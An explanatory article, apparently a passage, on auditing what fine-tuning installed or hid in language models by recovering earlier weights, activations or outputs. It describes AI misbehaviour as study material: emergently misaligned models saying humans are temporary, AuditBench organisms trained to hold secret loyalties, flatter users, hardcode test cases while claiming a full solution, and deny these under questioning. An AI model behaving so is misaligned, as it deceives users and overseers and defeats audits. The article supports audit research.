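# Recovering a model's pre-fine-tuning behaviour to audit what fine-tuning installed or hid

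## What fine-tuning changes and what an auditor wants to recover

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that already works. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, to teach a model a particular job or tone, to make it refuse certain requests, and occasionally to remove knowledge. It changes the model's weights and therefore its answers, sometimes on subjects the fine-tuning data didn't cover. An auditor looking for those changes wants to know what the model would have said before fine-tuning, so that they can compare a suspicious answer with the earlier one or a reasonable approximation of it.

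In *em-risky_financial-broad*, a developer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face (cds-jb) trained Alibaba's chat model Qwen3-14B on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice. As expected, the resulting model recommends pouring clients' money into short-term speculative assets. Its behaviour also changed on prompts unrelated to money. When asked for three thoughts, it wrote that "humans are just temporary beings" and that the future belongs to AIs with no need of morality or empathy. A second model, acting as judge, rated 33.5% of its answers to eight general questions as misaligned, with 50 answers per question. The original Qwen3-14B scored 0.0% on the same questions.

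Researchers call this spread from a narrow dataset to unrelated questions *emergent misalignment*, and it also occurs in other models. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on risky financial advice, and 464 of its 1,344 answers (34.5%) to prompts from outside that domain were misaligned. The spread can be avoided, as cds-jb showed by training a second version of the first model with an added penalty for departing from Qwen3-14B's behaviour on ordinary prompts. This version still gives misaligned answers about money, but 0.0% of its answers to the general questions are misaligned, so an auditor who asked only those questions would conclude that the training had done nothing.

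### Tokens, layers and weights

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It assigns each token a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update to each token's vector, partly from the vectors of earlier tokens, and adds it to that vector. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value for one token after one layer is a residual stream activation. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, the model draws the next token from them, and the process repeats.

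Pre-training sets the weights, the billions of numbers inside those layers, by training the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. A model that has only been pre-trained is a base model. Post-training is what developers do afterwards to make the model a usable assistant, such as training it on example conversations and on people's preferences between answers. Papers often use "base" for whatever checkpoint (saved set of weights) the fine-tuning started from. For example, Qwen3-14B is described as the base model in the card for the financial-advice model, although it is already a chat model. "Earlier model" is a safer name for that starting point.

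The financial-advice model was fine-tuned with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a correction to it. The model then computes with W + sBA, where B and A are thin matrices and s is a fixed scale. A 5,000-by-5,000 matrix has 25 million entries, while a rank-32 correction to it needs only 320,000. An auditor can recover the earlier model exactly by switching off the correction, as long as it is stored in a separate file, called an adapter. This no longer works once the developer has added the correction to W and published only the sum.

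Some notation. Write θ_earlier and θ_ft for the weights before and after fine-tuning. Write h_earlier(ℓ, j) and h_ft(ℓ, j) for the two models' residual stream activations after layer ℓ at token position j, given the same input x. The activation difference is then

δ(ℓ, j) = h_ft(ℓ, j) − h_earlier(ℓ, j).

Much of model diffing, the study of what changed between two models, uses this quantity, including *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025). The subtraction is legitimate because fine-tuning usually keeps the architecture, vocabulary and vector width the same. Sharma and Trivedi (2026) observe in *Representational Inertia* that both activations therefore lie in the same space, but that this doesn't guarantee one model can use the other's activations, which has to be tested.

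### Three things one might recover

"The model before fine-tuning" can mean its weights, its activations on a given input, or its distribution over answers to that input. These form a chain:

θ_earlier and x → h_earlier(ℓ, j) at every layer and position → probabilities of the next token

The first arrow follows from the definition of a forward pass, in which the weights and the text determine every activation. The second depends on which layer the activations come from. Activations after the last layer determine the logits through one remaining matrix, which is itself part of the weights. Activations from the middle of the stack determine the logits only once a set of later layers has processed them. If those layers are the earlier model's own, they produce exactly the earlier distribution. An auditor who feeds recovered mid-stack activations into the fine-tuned model's later layers is assuming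 that those layers will treat them as the old ones did.

An auditor can't work out the activations from the outputs alone, or the weights from the activations. Most current models rescale the final vector to a standard size before they compute logits, so doubling that vector changes the activation but leaves every probability the same. Matching the earlier model's answers therefore doesn't show that one has matched its internal state. Similarly, reordering the hidden units inside a layer, along with their connections, changes θ but leaves every residual stream activation the same. That ambiguity is harmless. Trigger phrases are a more serious problem, because two models can agree, for all practical purposes, on every prompt an auditor tries and still differ on a phrase nobody typed. Of the three targets, only the weights cover inputs that no one has thought of.

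Most audit questions concern the last link in the chain, and there "what the model would have said" is a distribution, of which any one reply is a single draw. The 0.0% for Qwen3-14B rests on 400 answers. A behaviour with a true rate of one in 200 would stay out of sight in 400 independent draws about one time in seven. Auditors who can read probabilities have an alternative to sampling, which is to fix an answer in advance and ask how likely each model finds it. Haseeb and Tahir score a fixed answer y to prompt x as

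q(y | x) = (1/|y|) Σ_t log P(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1}),

the average log-probability per token. They then take the score of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one, and ask how far the gap moved between the earlier model and the fine-tuned one. For the finance model it moved towards the misaligned answer on all 50 pairs in their main set. This is a sensitive measure of change and a poor one of frequency, since a model can come to find a bad answer more likely and still almost never produce it. Haseeb and Tahir accordingly measure generated answers separately.

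### What the auditor can reach

Which of these targets an auditor can recover depends on access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access by depth. Black-box access lets an evaluator send queries and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of internals, such as logits or activations, and white-box access gives a full view of activations and gradients. The paper lists sampling from checkpoints saved during training as a black-box method, while *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a framework for investigating AI incidents, counts checkpoints as white-box. They differ because the first means querying a checkpoint through an interface and the second means having the file. A single scale of depth leaves out how many models the auditor can access, which matters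 separately for a before-and-after comparison. An auditor who has only text from both models can compare them directly, but one who has all the weights of the fine-tuned model and no earlier model has to estimate the "before" half of the comparison.

| Access | What the auditor can get of the earlier model | Methods it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Both checkpoints | Weights, activations and answers, all exactly | Running both models; activation differences; stitching; weight differences; every output comparison |
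| Fine-tuned weights only | An approximation of activations or answers | Steering vectors; projections; removing part of the weights; comparison with a substitute model |
| Output scores only | Answer probabilities, if the interface also serves the earlier model | Logit differences; scoring fixed answers under each model |
| Text only | Sampled answers, on the same condition | Comparing how often each model shows a behaviour; varied prompting |

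The third row depends on how many token scores the interface returns. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West et al., 2026) subtracts the earlier model's logits from the fine-tuned model's for every token in the vocabulary and looks for tokens whose logits consistently rise. Many of the informative changes are in tokens that neither model is likely to produce, so an API that returns scores for only the few most likely tokens would omit them.

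Outside auditors have mostly worked with the kinds of access at the bottom of the table. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations. Apollo Research, which does such evaluations, writes in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently outsiders often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. But OpenAI gave outside assessors of GPT-5 early checkpoints. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an API that served the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, along with the raw chain of thought, the model's written reasoning before it answers. A variant like this can serve as a reference model, though it need not be the checkpoint the released model came from. Access arrangements are still changing. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November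 2026) describes OpenAI bringing Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce into a secure on-site environment.

### Model organisms and AuditBench

Testing a recovery method requires models whose hidden changes are already known. Researchers build such models deliberately and call them model organisms, the term biologists use for species such as fruit flies and mice. The financial-advice model is one. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56, all from Meta's chat model Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and designed them to be hard to catch just by questioning them.

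Each AuditBench model plays a fictitious assistant, "PRISM-4 from Nexus Research", with one of 14 behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation. Others appear only in certain settings. One model leans towards Russia's geopolitical interests in conversations about policy, another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everybody else normally, and a third, when given an impossible programming problem, hardcodes the test cases and presents the result as a complete solution.

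The first stage trains the behaviour into a rank-64 LoRA adapter, using either demonstrations or synthetic documents. For the demonstrations, a version of Claude without harmlessness training acts out the behaviour in 3,000 conversations. Llama learns to imitate the assistant's side of these, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations so that it stays normal elsewhere. The 40,000 synthetic documents describe fictional evaluations in which researchers observed PRISM-4 behaving this way. With this method, Llama sees no conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, but it still shows it when told that it is PRISM-4.

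Models at this point often admit to the behaviour under direct questioning, so a second stage trains them not to confess. An automated attacker uses direct questions, role-play and tricks to question Claude, which again plays PRISM-4. When Claude confesses, another model rewrites the reply to remove the admission. Half of the organisms then get supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the edited conversations. The other half get Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that learns from both good and bad examples, with the edited replies as the good ones and the confessions as the bad. Both versions mix in 1,000 conversations that display the behaviour, so that the model doesn't lose it while learning not to confess. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of instilling them and two kinds of training against confession make 56 organisms.

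Sheshadri and colleagues tested each model on 50 scenarios. Every organism showed its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did. Confessions became much rarer, and KTO reduced them more than SFT did. The organisms are probably still fairly easy test cases, because their behaviours came from narrow, explicit training, and Minder and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning leaves far more legible traces in the activations than broad chat training does. Llama 3.3 also has oddities of its own, so an auditor can find a real behaviour that nobody trained into the model on purpose.

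### Installed and suppressed behaviour

The two stages of AuditBench illustrate two things an auditor might look for. The first stage *installs* a preference for Russia's interests that nobody intended the original Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to have. The second *suppresses* a confession that the model would have given after the first.

Exposing the loyalty and recovering the confession require different earlier models. An auditor can expose the loyalty by comparing the fine-tuned model's answers to policy questions with the original Llama's. The original Llama had no loyalty to confess, so recovering the confession requires the model as it stood between the two training stages. Sheshadri and colleagues froze the first adapter, trained a second one on top and then summed the two, so an auditor can return to that intermediate model only if the adapters are available separately. Even at that stage,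 most of the organisms trained on demonstrations did not confess reliably, though all those trained on documents confessed frequently.

An auditor can find installed behaviour by giving the fine-tuned model the right prompt, but needs a reference model to notice that a behaviour has been suppressed. Some tools are built to find only one of the two. Kocher and colleagues rank tokens by how much fine-tuning *raised* their logits, which suits installed behaviour but leaves out any token whose logit fine-tuning lowered.

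Some behaviour that fine-tuning appears to install may already have been present in the base model. Post-training suppresses much of what a base model would say, and later fine-tuning can erode that suppression. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) raises this possibility for models with emergent misalignment and compares seven of them with their base models on 320 harmful questions. In six of the seven, the questions that drew worse answers from the base model tended to draw worse answers from the misaligned model too. The average correlation was only 0.30, so inheritance from the base model can be at most a modest part of the explanation. Still, an auditor who compares the misaligned model only with the chat model it was fine-tuned from would count all of its bad answers as new, including any that the base model was already giving.

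## Choosing or rebuilding the earlier model

A released model usually has more than one predecessor. A developer turns a base model into a chat model, someone else fine-tunes the chat model, and an auditor could compare the result with either. For the same text, layer and token, the activation differences satisfy

h_ft − h_base = (h_ft − h_chat) + (h_chat − h_base).

The same identity holds for weights and for the log-probability of a fixed answer. Subtracting the base model leaves the effects of all post-training, whereas subtracting the last chat checkpoint leaves only those of the final stage. An auditor who suspects that a contractor planted a loyalty in the final stage should therefore use the chat checkpoint. If the auditor suspects the developer's own post-training, the chat checkpoint is a poor reference, because any loyalty it already has cancels out.

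When the base model is the reference, the differences include the change from text predictor to assistant, which could hide the change the auditor is looking for. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* tested this on models that had learned false facts from synthetic documents. An AI agent read the activation differences and guessed what the fine-tuning was for. It did about as well when the reference was the base model as when it was the chat model, although the trace was fainter with the base model. But these were narrow fine-tunes, so the result gives little assurance that an auditor could find a subtler trace this way.

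The base model is the right reference for testing whether post-training created a behaviour or only strengthened it. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer a factual question correctly until the user states a wrong answer, and then agree with the user. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they traced this to two groups of attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. Early heads carry the user's opinion, and late heads retrieve the answer. They measured an early head's effect by taking its output from a run without the wrong opinion, inserting it into a run with that opinion, and checking how far the model moved back towards the correct answer.

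Most of this mechanism was already in the base model. Seven of the ten strongest early heads and nine of the ten strongest late heads were the same in both checkpoints. A regression of the heads' effects in the chat model on their effects in the base model gave a slope of 1.01 for the late heads and 1.33 for the early ones, so post-training left answer retrieval almost unchanged and amplified the response to a stated opinion. Chen and colleagues also report that the chat model's ten strongest early heads have more than twice the effect they have in the base model. That figure probably overstates the change, because those heads were selected for having the largest effects in the chat model.

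Even a checkpoint from just before the suspect stage only shows how that stage changed a model already shaped by earlier training. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trains models with SFT, direct preference optimization (DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers) and GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning). Each stage starts from the model the previous one produced, so a stage's own effect can't be separated from what earlier stages left behind using a single sequence. The study therefore compares five sequences, including DPO and GRPO in both orders. An auditor normally has only one sequence, and so can tell what a stage did to this model but not what it would do to another.

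A model card may name the wrong parent or none, so whether the supposed earlier model is the parent is also worth checking. *Witness Overlap* (2026) does this from the weights, using a third model of the same family for comparison, and identified which of two language models was the parent in 95.3% of cases. Most of the tests used models fine-tuned directly from a base model, so the method's accuracy on longer chains is less certain. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) needs only the log-likelihoods that each model gives to fixed texts. It relies on the finding that a fine-tuned model inherits its parent's fit to the parent's training examples.

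### Asking a base model a question

A base model continues documents. After "What is the capital of France?" it may write "Paris" or another quiz question, because both are common continuations on the web. Its response therefore depends on the document in which the auditor places the question and on how they sample the continuation.

Chat models use a chat template, a set of special markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. They learn what the markers mean in post-training. In the experiments for *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when prompted in chat format, so it got a plain instruction to answer the question, while the chat model kept its template. The word "philosophy" appeared in 34% of the chat model's answers to introspective prompts and in fewer than 9% of the base model's. Because both the weights and the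 prompt format differed, this comparison can't show how much of the gap post-training caused.

*As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) separated the effect of the new weights from that of the chat template by also testing the chat model without its template. Across eight pairs of base and chat models, Maczan asked questions that invite a model to talk about itself and counted disclaimers such as "I'm just a language model". The base models gave them in 12% of answers, and the chat models in 36% without the template and 53% with it. A simple base-versus-chat comparison would show a 41-point gap, of which 24 points appear with the new weights and 17 only with the template.

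Claims to have experiences, such as "I feel", appeared in 5.5% of the base models' answers, 15% of the chat models' answers in plain text, and 1% of the chat models' answers with the template. An auditor who compared the base models only with the chat models using the template would conclude that post-training had slightly reduced such claims, although in plain text the chat models made them almost three times as often as the base models.

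Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, also tested the remaining combination, the base model with the chat template. They had 120 pairs of models predict what people did in bargaining, persuasion and similar games. With each model in its usual format, the base model predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons, a ratio of 9.7 to 1. The ratio was 5.0 to 1 when both models got plain text and 5.3 to 1 when both got the template. The base models could handle the template because they didn't have to write anything. Shapira and colleagues supplied a partly written answer, read the probabilities of a few decision words, and dropped pairs in which either model put too little probability on those words.

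The direction of a difference between base and chat models seems more reliable than its magnitude. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) supports this. At every size of Qwen2.5 tested, the chat model agreed with a reference ranking more than the base model did, with or without the template, but the template made some of the margins much larger.

Worked examples in the prompt help a base model answer questions, but they don't make it behave like an assistant in other respects. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), three examples raised the accuracy of the base version of Gemma-2-9B by 20 to 54 percentage points, yet the model followed the requested numbered-step format at most 22% of the time. Because a base model will copy the attitude of the examples as well as their layout, examples used in an audit should be about something unrelated to the suspected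 behaviour.

Sampling also matters, and temperature is the usual way to control it. At temperature 0 the model always produces its most likely token, and at 1 it draws from its own probabilities. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), which compares the style of model and human writing, GPT-3.5-turbo did very well at temperature 1 and very badly at 0 when continuing text. An auditor who decodes both models at 0 for reproducibility may therefore see an unrepresentative continuation from one of them.

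Frequencies also need caution because a chat model may choose one of several acceptable answers more often than its base model did, even if no one trained it to prefer that answer. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) measures how far models' answers stray from a target distribution, using total variation distance, which runs from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). In three model families, the chat model strayed further than its base model, by an average of 0.15 to 0.34. In OLMo-2, the error grew at every post-training stage.

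### Putting the same question to both models

If the earlier model is a chat model with the same template, as it is for the financial-advice model and the AuditBench organisms, the auditor can give both models identical prompts and settings. If it is a base model, the following procedure avoids most of the problems.

1. Write the question as a plain document that either model could continue, and stop just before the answer. Chen and colleagues ended theirs with "The answer is (". They also replaced "I believe the answer is (B)" with a bare assertion, because "I" refers to the user only for a model that has learned the conventions of a conversation. Run the fine-tuned model on this plain text and again with the same wording inside its chat template.

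2. Score a fixed set of answers D before generating any text. Shapira and colleagues compute p(a) / Σ_{d∈D} p(d), the probability of answer a as a share of the probability of all the listed answers. Report the denominator as well. If it is small, the model was about to write something else, and the share means little. Their cut-off was an average of 80%.

3. For longer answers, let the fine-tuned model write one and feed it to the reference model a token at a time. At each position, record the rank η that the reference model gives to the fine-tuned model's preferred token. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) calls a position unshifted if η = 1, marginal if η is 2 or 3, and shifted if it is higher.

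4. Sample both models freely at temperature 1, with several wordings of each question, and compare how often the behaviour appears.

5. Attribute a difference to the weights only if it appears when both models receive plain text. A difference that needs the template still matters, since users meet the model in that format, but the auditor should report it as a joint effect of weights and format.

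The third step usually shows that the two models agree at almost every position. In *The Imitation Game* (2026), 78.9% of positions were unshifted and only 5.5% were shifted for the more heavily changed of two trained models. The base model might still have given a different answer on its own, because at each position it is given everything the fine-tuned model has already written, and most models will finish a refusal that begins "I'm sorry, but". The first few tokens therefore deserve more weight than the average across positions. Some shifted positions are also uninformative. *Nudging* (2024) found that base and chat models disagree most where the base model is uncertain, and several continuations may be equally good there.

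### Rebuilding lost weights from several fine-tunes

Sometimes the earlier model isn't available. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares chat models with their base models but leaves out Phi-4 because Microsoft withheld its base model over safety concerns. In other cases only merged LoRA weights are public.

Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, showed that several merged models can give the original away. Suppose n models all come from one unknown model by LoRA. For any one weight matrix,

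W′_i = W + M_i, with rank(M_i) ≤ r, for i = 1, …, n.

The auditor has the matrices W′_i and wants W. The method, Spectral DeTuning, looks for the shared matrix and the low-rank corrections that together fit best:

minimise Σ_i ‖W′_i − (W + M_i)‖² over W and all M_i, subject to rank(M_i) ≤ r.

Solving for everything at once is hard, but each half is easy when the other half is fixed. The method starts with the average of the fine-tuned matrices as its estimate of W, then alternates:

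- With W fixed, the best M_i is the rank-r truncation of W′_i − W. A singular value decomposition writes that difference as a sum of rank-one matrices in order of size, and the method keeps the r largest.
- With the M_i fixed, the best W is the average of W′_i − M_i.

The method solves for each matrix separately and requires neither training data nor running the model. Horwitz and colleagues used it to recover Mistral-7B in under five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards. They got better results by starting with rank-1 corrections and raising the rank limit whenever progress stalled. With this schedule, over 95% of layers in the image generator Stable Diffusion reached high precision, compared with fewer than 40% without it.

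The auditor can't recover W from a single fine-tune, because any matrix of rank r or less can serve as M_1, and setting W = W′_1 − M_1 then fits the data perfectly. For example, M_1 = 0 makes W equal to the fine-tuned weights. With two fine-tunes, W cancels from W′_1 − W′_2 = M_1 − M_2, but infinitely many pairs of rank-r matrices have that difference. Three fine-tunes are enough in principle if their corrections are unrelated and r is small, because the directions in M_1 are then the ones that W′_1 − W′_2 and W′_1 − W′_3 have in common.

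Horwitz and colleagues used between 5 and 12 fine-tuned models. They measured error as the base-10 logarithm of the mean squared difference between true and estimated weights, averaged over layers. Lower values are better, but they can't be compared across different models.

| Model | Fine-tunes used | Error of one fine-tune | Error of their average | Error after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT (image classifier) | 5 | −4.6 | −5.2 | −15.9 |
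| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5 | −6.9 | −7.5 | −17.8 |
| Mistral-7B after SFT | 12 | −8.7 | −9.3 | −16.5 |
| Mistral-7B after DPO | 8 | −9.9 | −10.8 | −22.1 |

An error of −22 corresponds to a typical mistake of about 10⁻¹¹ per weight. The recovered Mistral model's answers were also very close in meaning to the original's. The Stable Diffusion adapters came from a public marketplace, so the method doesn't depend on adapters made specially for it. Higher ranks make recovery harder. In one set of runs on the image classifier with five fine-tunes, the error rose from −15.6 at rank 8 to −4.8 at rank 32, where the original weights were hardly recovered.

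An auditor without the original model can't compute this error but can measure how well the equation fits, and on Stable Diffusion the fit had a correlation of 0.994 with the true error. However, a good fit doesn't show that the recovered model is the original. If a developer fine-tuned the base model in private and then made ten LoRA variants from the result, the method would return the privately fine-tuned weights, because those are what the variants share. Anything installed in the private stage would be in both the variants and the recovered model, so comparing them wouldn't reveal it.

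Spectral DeTuning needs several merged LoRA fine-tunes, and Horwitz and colleagues left full fine-tuning, which can change every weight freely, as an open problem. *LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) still describes the 2024 method as the state of the art in weight recovery and proposes a defence against it. The publisher removes the largest singular components from each weight matrix before release, hides them in the adapters, and keeps part of each adapter behind a hardware key. In tests of this defence on Stable Diffusion, the weights Spectral DeTuning recovered were far from the originals, even with many adapters to work from.

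Other researchers have used only one modified model by assuming more about how it was modified. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies knowledge edits, which overwrite a single fact by adding a rank-one matrix to one weight matrix. Such an edit has to be strong enough to override the old fact, so it tends to dominate the largest singular components of the edited matrix. Removing those components restored the original model's next token in up to 94% of cases for GPT2-XL, 80% for Llama 3 and 63% for Qwen2.5. But the number of components to remove varies by model. Removing only the largest reversed 87% of edits in GPT2-XL and 5% in Llama 3. An auditor without the original model to check against wouldn't know how many to remove.

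Later work suggests why edits can be reversed. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) finds that edits suppress the original facts without erasing them, and that one learned mask over the edited weights can reverse many edits, including ones it wasn't trained on. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) reverses the edits to chosen facts, one or fifty at a time, in models with 100 edits, and in most settings comes close to its reference model on those facts. Ordinary fine-tuning spreads smaller changes over many matrices, so these success rates don't apply to it.

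### Retraining towards a base model: gpt-oss-20b-base

OpenAI released the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b in August 2025 without its base model. Within two weeks Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and researcher at Meta, published a version that continues text as a base model does. Morris trained a rank-16 adapter on three layers with ordinary web text, according to the *gpt-oss-20b-base* model card on Hugging Face. The adapter has about 60 million parameters, equal to 0.3% of the model's 21 billion. The sample outputs look like a base model's. Given a question about the capital of France, the model continued with more quiz questions, starting with "Who is the president of Peru?"

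Morris reasoned that if most of the pre-trained knowledge was still in the weights, a small low-rank change might restore the old behaviour. According to VentureBeat (2025), he claims to have recovered the base model's distribution over text "with some error", but not its weights. Nobody outside OpenAI can measure that error without the real base model.

The adapter's small size is weaker evidence that the original base model was recovered than it looks. Training a capable model to predict web text will make its output resemble web text, whether or not the result matches what OpenAI had before post-training. The original base model's output may not have closely resembled ordinary web text. VentureBeat mentions critics who suspect that OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models heavily on synthetic data. If some of that data was used in pre-training, training on web text would move the model away from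 its earlier state.

Better evidence for recovery comes from memorised text. The new model reproduced three of the six book excerpts that Morris tried, word for word. A brief run of training on web pages is unlikely to have taught it those passages, so they were probably still stored in gpt-oss-20b. Showing that the adapter brought them out would also require knowing how the unmodified model does on the same excerpts without its chat template. Even then, a model can recall a passage from pre-training while giving all other text quite different probabilities from those the original base model gave.

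The new model also retains traces of post-training. It can still do reasoning tasks with the original chat template, though somewhat less well than before, whereas Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a true base model, produced gibberish when given its family's template. The new model sometimes acts like a polite chatbot when a prompt is laid out like a conversation, but this is weaker evidence because pre-training data contain conversations too. The adapter seems to have added a way of continuing text while leaving much of the post-training in place.

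A stronger test would use a chat model whose base model is public. Morris told VentureBeat that Qwen's instruct models were next. One could retrain such a model in the same way and compare the result with the true base model, token by token, on text that neither the adapter nor the auditor had used before. As a control, a model with the same vocabulary but a different pre-training history should get the same retraining. If the retrained chat model is no closer to its base model than the control is, the retraining has taught a style without recovering anything specific to that base model.

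A second check works even when the base model is missing. The auditor could repeat the retraining on two quite different collections of text. If both attempts recover the same old model, they should agree on subjects that neither collection covers. If each drifts towards its own training text, the auditor has created two new models rather than recovered the old one. Agreement wouldn't prove that they recovered the old model, because both attempts might preserve the same leftovers of post-training.

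For now, an auditor can use a retrained model like this to look for knowledge that survived fine-tuning. If it states a fact that the fine-tuned model denies, and the fact wasn't in the retraining text, the fact was probably already in the weights. If it doesn't state the fact, the earlier model may never have learned it, or the retraining may have failed to bring it out. The auditor also can't assume that a behaviour was as frequent in the earlier model as it is in the retrained one.

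Auditors who have only one fine-tuned model can also use a model from another family as the reference, or train a reference to match the fine-tuned model's activations, but neither is the earlier model. The table gives the best reference for each level of access.

| Access available | Best reference | What the comparison can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints from every stage | The checkpoint just before the suspect stage | What that stage changed in this model, on the prompts tried | What the stage would do to a different starting model |
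| Fine-tuned model and last chat checkpoint | The chat checkpoint, with the same template | What the final stage added or suppressed | Anything the chat checkpoint already had |
| Fine-tuned model and base model | The base model, with matched plain text | Whether a behaviour predates post-training | Which stage added or amplified it |
| Several merged LoRA fine-tunes of one missing model | The shared weights, recovered by Spectral DeTuning | What each fine-tune changed | Changes that all the fine-tunes share |
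| One fine-tuned model only | An approximation or a substitute | Leads to follow up, and knowledge that survives in the weights | What the earlier model would have said, or how often |
| Text from both models through an interface | The earlier version, with the same prompts and settings | Differences in how often each model shows a behaviour | Internal changes, and behaviour too rare to sample |

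## Testing how much of the earlier model's computation survives

Retraining gpt-oss-20b on web text could recover its base model only if post-training had left most of the base model's computation in the weights. If fine-tuning overwrites the earlier computation, an auditor who has only the fine-tuned model can't recover much by any method. Researchers have tested whether the computation survives by retraining the fine-tuned model on its old task to see how quickly the ability returns, and by feeding it the earlier model's activations to see whether it can still use them.

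### Wrappers and reverse fine-tuning

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to count how often a given letter occurs in a string, with nearly all the questions about the letter *a*, and then fine-tuned it to count *b*. In the fine-tuning strings, *b* always occurred exactly once more than *a*, so the model could answer correctly by using its existing ability to count *a*s and adding one. It seems to have done roughly that, because it counted *b* well only in strings with this pattern. Jain and colleagues call the extra step a wrapper, meaning a small change on top of an old ability that makes the ability seem lost.

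Fine-tuning at a low learning rate suppressed the model's ability to count *a*s but did not remove it. Deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability and made the model worse at the new task. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, could still predict the number of *a*s from the intermediate layers.

They also introduced reverse fine-tuning, which trains the fine-tuned model again on data from its original task. Models that had seen many *b* questions in pre-training relearned to count *a* within 100 to 1,000 steps, while models that had relied on the shortcut needed about 3,000. A comparison model pre-trained to count *b* took 4,500 steps to learn to count *a*, and did so only at the higher learning rate. Compared with that model, the first group had a large head start and the second a modest one.

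Jain and colleagues repeated the test with models that write short children's stories. They pre-trained the models on stories with features such as plot twists, then fine-tuned them to leave the twists out. One of these models wrote twists in 12% of its stories, the same as a control model that had never seen twists in pre-training. After 30 steps of reverse fine-tuning, it wrote twists in 56% of its stories and the control in 31%. After 300 steps the figures were 69% and 44%, and by 3,000 steps the control had caught up. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each probably comes from about 16 stories, but the pattern fits the counting results. It also shows that only the early steps are informative, because an auditor who trains for longer can't tell a revived ability from a newly taught one.

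*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar tendency in larger language models. Further fine-tuning quickly moved aligned models back towards the distribution they had learned in pre-training, and the effect was stronger in bigger models.

### Stitching in the earlier model's activations

Reverse fine-tuning changes the weights that the auditor wants to inspect. Sharma and Trivedi avoid this by leaving both models' weights alone and exchanging activations between them. For a chosen layer ℓ, the procedure is:

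1. Run the earlier model and the fine-tuned model on the same text as far as layer ℓ.
2. At every token position j, overwrite h_ft(ℓ, j) with h_earlier(ℓ, j).
3. Let the fine-tuned model's remaining layers finish the computation and choose the next token.
4. Add that token to the text and repeat, so that the replacement covers the answer as well as the prompt.

They call this cross-checkpoint activation stitching, or CAST, and write it as

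CAST(M_ft, M_earlier, ℓ)(x) = M_ft(x | do(H_ft(ℓ) = H_earlier(ℓ))),

where H(ℓ) collects the activations at all positions after layer ℓ, and "do" marks a value that the experimenter imposes. Each layer passes only the residual stream to the next, so the result is the same as a hybrid model with the earlier model's first ℓ layers and the fine-tuned model's other layers. With ℓ at the last layer, almost nothing of the fine-tuned model is left, and a return to the old behaviour is close to trivial. A return at half depth is more surprising, because half of the fine-tuned layers still run and could in principle restore what training installed.

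A fine-tuned model shows *representational inertia* at layer ℓ, over a set of prompts B, if

CAST(M_ft, M_earlier, ℓ)(x) ≈ M_earlier(x) for prompts x in B.

The sign ≈ means a match on some measure of the behaviour, such as how often the model refuses, rather than identical wording. Inertia is a property of a model, a layer and a set of prompts together. Fine-tuning doesn't train the later layers to handle the old activations, so the stitched model could have kept its new behaviour or produced gibberish.

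### What the layer sweeps found

Sharma and Trivedi repeated the stitch at one layer after another. Their models included two emergently misaligned ones, versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on bad medical advice. The larger one gave misaligned answers to 35.6% of general questions. Using the original model's activations at layer 19, about 40% of the way through the model, lowered the rate to 13.5%, and using them at layer 20 instead lowered it to 5.0%.

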